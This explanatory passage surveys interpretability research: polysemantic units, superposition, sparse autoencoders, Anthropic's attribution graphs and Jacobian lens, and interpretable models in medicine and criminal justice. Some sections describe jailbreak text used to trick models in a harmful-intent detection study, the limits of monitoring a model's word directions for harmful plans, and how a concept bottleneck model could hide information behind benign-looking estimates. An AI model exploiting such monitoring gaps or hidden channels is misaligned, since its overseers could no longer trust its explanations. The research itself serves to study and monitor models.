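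They judged the images by eye, showed only a few rows of them, and did not count how often a row made sense. The result may also be due more to looking at top images than to the directions themselves. Suppose a layer has two units, and dogs give activations near (5, 1), cars near (1, 5) and chairs near (1, 1). In the random direction (0.9, 0.3), dogs score about 4.8, cars 2.4 and chairs 1.2, so the top images are all dogs. In the direction (−0.5, −0.8), they are all chairs. As long as a layer places similar images close together, almost any direction will have top images with something in common, whether or not the network uses that direction.

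Four years later, the rotation test in Network Dissection set a stricter standard, and individual channels did far better on it than random mixtures. Szegedy and colleagues had asked only whether the top images shared something, while Bau and colleagues looked for overlap with outlined concepts. Individual units may do better because the activation function's bend at zero acts on each unit separately. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) supports this explanation with a more formal argument.

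### The dog and flower channel

Another problem is that some units respond to things with no apparent connection. Researchers call these units polysemantic. Yosinski and colleagues found that channel 2 of conv5 responded to both dog faces and flowers, and other pictures from the period showed units that responded to both wheels and faces.

Some units that respond to varied images are easy to explain. The "grocery store" unit from the work on multifaceted visualisation responds to both fruit and shopfronts because both belong to its category. The channel that responds to dog faces and flowers is harder to explain because no category connects them. It might respond to a visual pattern that they share but people have no name for, such as dark spots inside a pale fringe. Or the network might use the channel for two separate purposes and rely on other channels to tell them apart. Neither live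 recording nor the selectivity measures that Gale and colleagues later used can distinguish between these explanations, because both methods describe one unit in isolation.

### Looking for the same unit in four networks

Another way to judge whether units are the natural parts of a network is to train it again and see whether the same units appear. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks that differed only in their random starting weights, all with nearly the same layout as AlexNet. The networks' first guesses were correct between 58.65% and 58.84% of the time.

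Units have no fixed order, so unit 7 in one network may correspond to unit 52 in another. Li and colleagues therefore ran the ImageNet validation images through the networks and computed the correlation between each unit's activations and those of every unit in the same layer of another network. They paired the units in two ways. One method matched each unit with its most correlated counterpart, even if several units shared that counterpart. The other used each unit only once and chose the pairs with the highest total correlation.

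In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Higher up, good matches became scarce.

| Layer | Channels with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% |
| conv2 | 37% |
| conv3 | 63% |
| conv4 | 92% |
| conv5 | 75% |

A low correlation need not mean that the other network lacks the information. If a unit in the second network is an equal mixture of k uncorrelated units from the first, all with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is 1/√k, which is about 0.71 for two units and 0.5 for four. Li and colleagues suggest a related possibility, in which one network covers the variety of human faces with six units and another covers it with five. One-to-one pairing then matches one of the six with an almost unrelated unit.

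To look for such groups, they trained a mapping that predicts each channel in one network as a weighted sum of the channels in the other. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed most of them to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 of the 96 channels was enough to predict each channel fairly well. In the second layer, the average was 2.5 of 256.

Li and colleagues concluded that in the first two layers some units carry a feature by themselves, while other features are spread over a few units. This is evidence against the idea that all rotations of a layer are equally good. If they were, separate training runs would end at unrelated rotations, and predicting a channel in one network would take a mixture of nearly all the channels in the other.

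The evidence is weaker for the second layer than for the first. The second layer's sparse mapping had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.514 under the heaviest penalty, so it left much of the variation unpredicted. From the third layer up, the mapping did poorly even with no penalty. A light penalty improved it. Since a mapping without a penalty could have used the same weights, training had probably not found the best ones. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the unmatched channels of conv4 are spread over groups or are unique to one network. It also doesn't directly contradict Szegedy and colleagues, whose claim was about the upper layers.

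Li and colleagues ended by asking whether networks consistently learn units like the wheel and face detectors because those units are useful, or whether the units are imperfect features that training happened to settle on.

### More features than units

The explanation that became standard in the 2020s is that polysemantic units are useful because they may let a layer represent more features than it has units, an arrangement called superposition. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog face.

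*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) treats features as directions, partly because of a well-known result about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". Neuroscientists had come to think of parts of the brain in a similar way. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), they have found or proposed codes spread over populations of cells in many regions, especially the motor cortex.

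In the toy model, a small network has to squeeze n features into m units and then recover them:

h = Wx

y = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

The list x gives the strength of each feature, h gives the activations of the m units, and each column of W is the direction for one feature. To recover a feature's strength, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a constant from b, and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the recovered strengths, y, and x. The units in h are linear, so their activations can be negative.

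Suppose three features, dog faces, flowers and wheels, have to share two units. They are most distinct when their directions are 120 degrees apart, with dog faces at (0.87, 0.5), flowers at (−0.87, 0.5) and wheels at (0, −1). The dot product of each direction is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. With b set to zero, the network behaves as follows.

| Present in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dot products (dog, flower, wheel) | Recovered features |
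|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Flower | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Dog face and flower | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly, because the bend at zero removes the interference from the other two. A recording from unit 2 would show equal responses to dog faces and flowers, but the network can still tell them apart because unit 1 responds to them in opposite ways.

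When two features occur together, each comes out at half strength, and all three together cancel out completely. Whether the network gains from sharing therefore depends on how rare the features are. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared error, added over the three features, is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give dog faces and flowers a unit each and always guess p for wheels, which has an error of p(1 − p).

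| Probability of each feature | Error when three features share two units | Error when the network drops wheels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Most things that can appear in a photograph or a sentence are absent most of the time, so superposition should often help. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same toy model, describes networks that combine the two strategies, overlapping some features and leaving out others. Packing in more features increases the interference between them, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) illustrates.

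This shows concretely how a network could have a unit that responds to both dogs and flowers without confusing the two, but it doesn't prove that channel 2 of conv5 works this way.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, a researcher has to find them without knowing what or how many they are. In 2023 two groups, one led by Cunningham and the other by Bricken, drew attention to the sparse autoencoder as a way to do this for language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations using a few features from a large set.

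As with a probe, the researcher starts by storing one layer's activations, h, here for a large collection of text or images without labels. An encoder turns each h into a much longer list of feature strengths:

f = max(0, Wₑh + bₑ)

A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from these strengths:

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is a direction in the original layer, and it becomes the autoencoder's proposal for one feature. In the basic version, training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

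L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The designer usually keeps the columns of W_d at length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns huge.

Suppose the decoder for the two-unit layer above has already learned the three correct directions and has no constant term. For a dog face, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the strength of the dog feature. This loss is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best strength is 0.9 instead of 1, so in this design the penalty that encourages sparsity also makes the reconstruction slightly too weak.

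The penalty can also distort the features themselves. A photograph of a dog among flowers gives the activations (0, 1), and representing them as one dog plus one flower incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for "dog among flowers", with the direction (0, 1), would reduce the penalty to λ. If the training photographs often show dogs in flower beds, the autoencoder can lower its loss by learning the combined feature. The ordinary dog feature then does not activate for those photographs, even though they contain dogs. Researchers call this kind of gap feature absorption.

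After training, someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually from the examples that activate it most. Oikarinen and colleagues' definition of a unit includes directions and autoencoder features, since each gives one number for every input. The tests for descriptions of single units therefore apply to learned features too, and they need to cover weak activations as well as the top examples.

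### From Dallas to Austin

At Anthropic, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the most detailed use of learned features that year. They compare their tools to a microscope and features to cells, though they warn that features, unlike cells, are not well defined.

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each token. Lindsey and colleagues trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features to replace the perceptrons. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts the perceptrons' output, so its features can take the place of the original units in the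 computation. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls the result a replacement model.

The replacement model makes mistakes, so for each prompt Lindsey and colleagues add "error nodes" that supply whatever it misses. They also copy the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer, remove the weak connections, and group related features by hand. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

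Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answers "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and another from features for "capital" to features that promote saying the name of a capital. The two paths met at features that promote saying "Austin". A shortcut operated alongside this two-step route.

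The graph describes the replacement model rather than Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made it give answers that were not capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento. A model that had only memorised the sentence would probably not respond this way.

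The procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effects measured on features before that layer must match the graph's direct connections and could not have contradicted it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answers.

The researchers estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In a study of rhyming couplets, for example, they found features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", active before the model began the second line, but in only about half of the poems. Either the model doesn't always plan ahead, or the transcoder had no features for the planned words.

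### Disappointing results in practice

Error nodes show how much of a computation the features fail to capture, but nobody can interpret them. If an answer depends heavily on error nodes, the graph leaves an important part of the computation unexplained.

The learned features also depend on the training run. Training starts from random weights, and different sets of features may have almost the same loss. If flowers seldom appear without dogs, one run might produce a dog feature and a flower feature, while another produces a dog feature and a "dog among flowers" feature. Researchers can't tell from the loss alone which set the original network uses. They can apply the matching test of Li and colleagues to features from separate runs, and should be wary of a feature that appears in only one.

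Even a feature that appears in every run might not be one that the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Synthetic data may not resemble a real model's activations, but the result is a reason to trust autoencoders less on real models, where the true features are unknown.

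Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on a practical task. They reasoned that if autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, the autoencoders should help with some useful task at least as well as simpler methods do. The task they chose was detecting harmful intent in requests from the activations of Gemma 2, a Google language model.

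The team deliberately made the task hard. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, extra text intended to trick the model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but only asked, for instance, how many words it had. The team trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, which included new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

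Smith and colleagues found that an ordinary linear probe on all the activations was almost perfect, even on new material. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new material. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The researchers had expected a detector based on a few features to cope better with new material, because it would have less room to learn accidental clues.

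They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This probe did significantly worse on the new material, which suggests that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct some of the relevant information.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar result when they compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary baselines across many datasets. The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues write that they were "initially tricked by promising results", but the advantage disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. They also suspect that lower reconstruction error is a poor guide to an autoencoder's usefulness.

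Average interpretability scores can also make an autoencoder seem more interpretable than it is. Smith and colleagues point out that the features active most often can be among the least interpretable. Suppose an autoencoder has 900 clear features, each active for one word in 10,000, and 100 unclear ones, each active for one word in ten. Then 90% of its features are clear, but more than 99% of the features active at a typical word are unclear. The team therefore tried weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

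One reasonable reply to these results is that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept. If so, an autoencoder should not have a feature for it, and the linear probe would be combining many other concepts. Smith and colleagues accept that this is possible, but still count the result against autoencoders as practical tools.

A probe also needs labelled examples of something the researcher already has in mind, while an autoencoder can reveal things nobody thought to look for. In the study, the autoencoder's features showed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have kept the linear probes from learning them. The autoencoder's advantage is real but limited, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could uncover similar faults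 in datasets.

DeepMind's team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them for exploring unexplained behaviour. That seems reasonable given the evidence. Linear probes are best suited to detecting known properties, so autoencoders that fail to beat them at that task may still be useful for discovery.

### Directions that correspond to words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a way to find meaningful directions without training a large dictionary of features. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that make a model more likely to output a particular word, either immediately or later.

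At each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Let h be this list after some layer. The gradient calculation used in training can also measure how a small change to h would alter the list after the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying J by the weights that turn the final list into word scores gives one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. Because J is an average, the direction for "ant" mainly reflects changes to h that promote the word across many contexts, rather than in one unusual sentence. The team calls this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such derivatives. To read an activation, the researcher ranks the words by how strongly h points in their directions.

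One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" ranked highly, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of h along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of h unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

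The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8", so that the exchange simply inserted a "6". To check this, the team exchanged the directions for the answers. Exchanging the animal directions took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answer directions, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has.

These word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations, but they had a disproportionate effect on reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each hidden intermediate step without using the lens, then split it in two. The part that lay along word directions carried roughly 10% to 15% of the representation's variance. Swapping this part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. This is another reason not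 to judge an autoencoder by its reconstruction error alone, since one that reproduced 90% of the variance could, in principle, lose the part used in reasoning.

The lens captures only part of the information in the model. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so information about the language must also exist in a form that the replacement did not affect. When the team suppressed the ten most active word directions at each token, accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed, but in the strongest version of the test the model failed almost all of the two-step questions.

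Gurnee and colleagues also report that the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers cannot make sense of some readings from later layers. They do not claim that monitoring these directions would catch every harmful plan, since the model might carry out a well-practised behaviour without using them.

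Anthropic also published responses it invited from outside experts, as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Nanda, who leads DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reports there that he reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses but to produce many false positives, and he would not be surprised if it failed to help with any given investigation. He adds that basically no existing interpretability technique is more reliable.

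The paper's title refers to a theory of how information becomes available for conscious report in the human brain. Gurnee and colleagues report similarities in function and structure, but take no position on how this kind of access relates to subjective experience. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, find many parallels but also an important difference. They predict that the brain uses dedicated neurons with long connections, concentrated in certain regions, whereas Claude's word directions run through ordinary units that also carry all the model's other information. They note that some recent recordings from the prefrontal cortex may show overlapping codes there too, but think the brain's physical constraints probably favoured specialised cells. If so, recording from single cells may work better for studying brains than recording from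 single units does for studying language models.

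## What interpretability costs in accuracy

The methods described so far don't change a network's accuracy, but they leave much of the network unexplained. Someone who needs the whole explanation can instead train a model simple enough to read, though it may make more mistakes. In 2016 many researchers believed that it nearly always would, and that the most accurate models had to be the hardest to understand.

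The claim is easier to check in a precise form. Let F be the set of all models that a team could train for a task, and let R be the set of those that people can understand. The cost of interpretability is then

cost = (lowest error in R) − (lowest error in F)

where both errors are on new data. The cost can't be negative, since every model in R is also in F, but it can be zero. In practice a team trains only some of the possible models, on limited data, and compares the best ones it finds. A measured cost can therefore be negative, for instance when a constraint stops a model from fitting accidents in a small training set.

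The loss in accuracy also depends on which models count as understandable. Suppose a network is wrong for 10% of patients, the best list of three rules for 12%, and the best list of ten rules for 10%. An interpretable model then loses no accuracy if doctors can follow ten rules, but loses two percentage points if they can follow only three. Measuring the loss therefore requires testing understanding as well as accuracy, for example by checking how well people predict the model's answers to cases they have not seen. It also requires putting as much effort into the interpretable model as into the network.

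### A chart without measurements

Early in 2016 David Gunning, a programme manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, showed a conference a chart of the trade-off. According to Nautilus, it had deep networks at one end, as the least understandable of modern methods, and decision trees at the other. (A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions, such as whether the patient is over 65.)

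The chart illustrates what many people in the field believed, but it is not evidence that they were right, because despite its appearance it does not plot experimental results. Gunning (2016) labels the explainability axis "notional" in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for a meeting that August with researchers seeking funding. The slides with the chart give no units, scores or dataset. Rudin (2018) reproduced a version of the chart in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* and complained that it "was not generated by any data". She also asked whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision tree algorithm with a 2018 deep learning model.

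Nautilus reported that Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, had built a neural network for a large insurance company but could not explain it to the client. He offered a rule-based model instead. The client chose it even though it was less accurate and every percentage point of accuracy mattered in that business. "They could relate to [it] more," Malioutov said.

The story shows that a mathematically sophisticated customer considered a model they could understand worth some loss of accuracy. Nautilus doesn't give either model's accuracy, so the size of the loss is unknown. It is also unknown whether more work on the rules would have closed the gap.

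### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and turns the sum into a probability. AUC is another name for AUROC, the ranking score mentioned earlier in connection with probes, so guessing scores 0.5. On a second set of patients, the networks were ahead by only about 0.02.

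The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, but it was less accurate than the networks. One rule that attracted attention was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A program that used this rule to decide who could stay at home would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk.

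The neural networks had learned from similar records, so the team assumed they had picked up the same pattern. The team could have removed it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but was more worried about patterns that the rule learner had not revealed. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which pregnant women also receive aggressive treatment, and a network learns that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but changing one weight would correct it. On the first set of patients, this decision lowered AUC by 0.09.

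Some medical researchers would rather rely on testing. Joel Dudley's group at the Icahn School of Medicine built a network that predicts diagnoses. In Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, he said he was less concerned about opacity if clinical trials could show that a model was safe. "A huge number of drugs we give are black boxes," he said. In the pneumonia project, however, a clinical trial was the next step, and the team feared that unknown patterns would harm patients during the trial.

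### An additive model that doctors can edit

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set of patients with a model designed to be both accurate and readable:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability p of death, and g turns it into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each fⱼ is a learned curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and a doctor can view it as a heat map. The program fits the single curves first, then adds the pairs that best account for the remaining errors. The pneumonia model has 46 features and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor can inspect the whole model in 56 graphs.

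The prediction for a patient is a sum that anyone can check. The baseline is about −2.2, a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else contributes, the total is −0.85, a risk of about 30%.

The additive model found the asthma pattern again, and a doctor could remove it by flattening one graph. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for a similar reason. Researchers in the 1990s had not noticed these two patterns because their rule learner had produced no rules about them. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract on the work, adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, without anyone knowing.

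Caruana and colleagues compared the additive models with other methods on the pneumonia data and on a newer task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
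| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and LogitBoost each combine many small models into one that is hard to read. The additive model with pairs scored 0.0083 higher than the better of the two on pneumonia and 0.0002 lower on readmissions, so in this comparison the readable model showed no meaningful loss of accuracy.

The comparison leaves out neural networks. If the networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, their AUC was around 0.863, slightly above that of the best additive model. Allowing for rounding, their lead over that model could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 0.01. These figures are roughly consistent with the AAAS abstract's claim that the additive models "appear to be as accurate as neural nets on healthcare problems". Caruana and colleagues did not report an additive model for the patients on whom the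 networks had led by 0.09, which would have been a harder test.

The readmission model is also hard to read in full, because it has 4,456 graphs, far more than any doctor will study. Caruana and colleagues therefore sort the graphs by how much each one adds to a particular patient's risk and display the top six. A doctor can follow an individual prediction this way, but can't rule out a dangerous pattern in the thousands of graphs that nobody has looked at.

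### Keeping the network and explaining it afterwards

A team that can't accept any loss of accuracy can leave the network unchanged and use the post-hoc tools described in earlier sections. These tools may even help raise accuracy, as when Zeiler and Fergus used pictures of AlexNet's layers to design a more accurate network. The risk with these tools is that their explanations may be wrong.

Any explanation shorter than the network has to be somewhat inaccurate. Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who led one of the projects that Gunning funded, told Scientific American that an honest explanation would trace the firing of every node, and that the result would be "completely uninterpretable to a human". Rudin similarly argues that an explanation that matched the network's computation perfectly would be the same as the network, so there would be no need to keep both.

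She also points out that an explanation can be accurate and still explain very little. In her example, the saliency maps of a dog photograph are almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps may correctly show which part of the picture the network used, but not why those pixels favour one answer over the other. People who present these maps usually show only the one for the correct class, which hides the problem.

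### A simpler copy of the network

Another approach is to train a readable model to imitate the network. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, chose a kind of decision tree whose questions are weighted sums. At branching point i, the tree sends input x to the right with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The filter wᵢ has one weight for each part of the input, and bᵢ is a constant. A larger β pushes the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. If wᵢ·x + bᵢ is 2, the tree sends the input to the right with probability 0.88 when β is 1 and 0.998 when β is 3. Each leaf, or endpoint of the tree, holds a fixed confidence for each class.

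A person can explain an answer by following the most likely path through the tree and looking at the filters on it. A tree with eight levels of questions has 255 filters, but only eight are on any one path. Each question is still harder to understand than "is the patient over 65?" because it involves every pixel at once.

Frosst and Hinton report that a tree trained with the help of the network did better on new data than one trained directly on the original examples. A network's outputs can contain more information than the labels. For an untidy 7, the label is just "7", while the network might give 7 a confidence of 0.9 and 1 a confidence of 0.1. So an opaque network can improve a readable model even if only the readable model is deployed. According to *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019), however, the tree was still less accurate than the deep network.

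A user can run the tree and accept the loss of accuracy, or run the network and treat the tree as its explanation. If the network is right 97% of the time and the tree gives the same answer 90% of the time, the tree is right between 87% and 93% of the time, depending on where they disagree. Someone who runs the network keeps the 97% accuracy, but in one case in ten the tree explains an answer the network did not give. Rudin considers that far too many for decisions about parole or medical treatment. LIME reduces such disagreements by approximating the model only near one input, but its explanation may not hold elsewhere.

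Even close agreement doesn't show that the copy and the original work the same way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history. If so, a copy that used race could reproduce many of the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

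### Networks that must show their evidence

Researchers can also build a restriction into the network, so that part of the explanation is true by design. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), by Lei and colleagues, did this for beer reviews. One network, the generator, reads the whole review and selects some of its words. Another, the encoder, has to predict the reviewer's rating from the selected words alone. Training minimises the error in the rating plus two penalties:

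λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and skipped words)

The researchers set λ₂ to twice λ₁ to favour connected phrases. Selecting three neighbouring words in the middle of a sentence involves two switches, so the penalty is 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 7λ₁. Selecting three scattered words involves six switches, which raises the penalty to 15λ₁.

Reviewers had rated several aspects of each beer, and people had marked the passages about each aspect in a set of test reviews. A later paper, *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019), reports how many of the words selected by this design and by an attention mechanism fell within those passages.

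| Aspect | Selected by the generator | Correct | Selected by attention | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 14% of words | 96.3% | 13% of words | 80.6% |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1% | 7% | 88.4% |
| Palate | 7% | 80.2% | 7% | 65.3% |

The generator clearly chose better evidence by human standards. The loss in accuracy is a separate question, measured by the increase in rating error when the encoder sees 7% of the words instead of all of them. The 2019 paper aimed to match systems that read the full text. The generator either keeps or drops each word, and this yes-or-no choice provides no gradient for training, so the paper introduced a variable that can be exactly 0 or 1 but can also take values in between. The new method's predictions had a lower error than the original's, so at least some of the original error came from the difficulty of training the generator rather than from the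 restriction to a few words.

The encoder doesn't receive the other words, which is a stronger guarantee than any saliency map provides. But the generator receives the whole review, so it could in principle learn to select a comma from every bad review and a full stop from every good one. The encoder could then predict the ratings very well from punctuation marks, even though the "rationale" would not explain why a review was good or bad.

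Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, pass everything the network extracts from an image through a layer in which each unit stands for a concept that people chose in advance. To identify a bird, the network first estimates concepts such as "yellow belly" and "black wings", and a final layer picks the species from those estimates. A user can see which concepts led to the answer and correct a wrong one. The training images need labels for every concept, which ordinary networks don't require. Koh and colleagues found that their models were competitive in accuracy with ordinary networks at identifying birds and grading knee X-rays.

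The loss of accuracy depends on the list of concepts. Suppose two species match on every concept in the list and differ only in the shape of the beak. Given 100 photographs of each and perfect estimates of the concepts, the final layer can do no better than chance, which is about 100 of the 200 right. An ordinary network can learn to use the beak. Adding "hooked beak" to the list would remove the loss, but someone has to know it is missing.

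A bottleneck model could also recover the lost accuracy by hiding extra information in its concept estimates. These are usually decimals, so the network could learn to output 0.91 for "yellow belly" when the beak is hooked and 0.94 when it is straight. The final layer could use the difference to separate the species, while a user would see only a confident estimate of belly colour in both cases. A bottleneck model that matches an ordinary network's accuracy may therefore have lost some of its interpretability. Rounding the estimates to 0 or 1 and measuring the accuracy again would help to detect this.

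Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues extended the design to language models in 2024 and found their text classifiers competitive with ordinary ones. Sorting reviews into positive and negative takes far fewer concepts than continuing an arbitrary text, so this result is weak evidence of the cost for a general-purpose language model.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin doesn't accept that readable models usually need these compromises. Her main claim is about structured data, or tables in which each column has a clear meaning, such as age or number of previous arrests. She argues that once someone has prepared the columns well, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between neural networks and much simpler models. This is plausible because the columns already supply the kind of useful features that a deep network has to construct from pixels.

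Her best-known example is a model for predicting arrests in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of three rules applies:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

Everyone else gets the prediction "no arrest". An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by searching for the list that minimises

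(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be included. On the Broward County data, the three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin notes that entering this much data is a source of error. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

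COMPAS is an odd choice for testing the trade-off, though. As Rudin says, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that secrecy and a long questionnaire did not make COMPAS more accurate. Her evidence on opaque machine learning models comes from other studies of repeat offending, which found standard and interpretable methods about equally accurate. Re-arrest may be hard to predict from such records by any method, in which case a complex model could add little accuracy.

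She also objects to measuring the loss of accuracy on a fixed dataset, because people who understand a model can use it to improve the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any given version of the data. The large gains came from reading the results, finding faults in the records and reprocessing them. Caruana and colleagues similarly found that their graph for heart rate had a strange shape because 91% of the patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. But post-hoc tools can also expose bad data, as LIME did with the headers of newsgroup messages.

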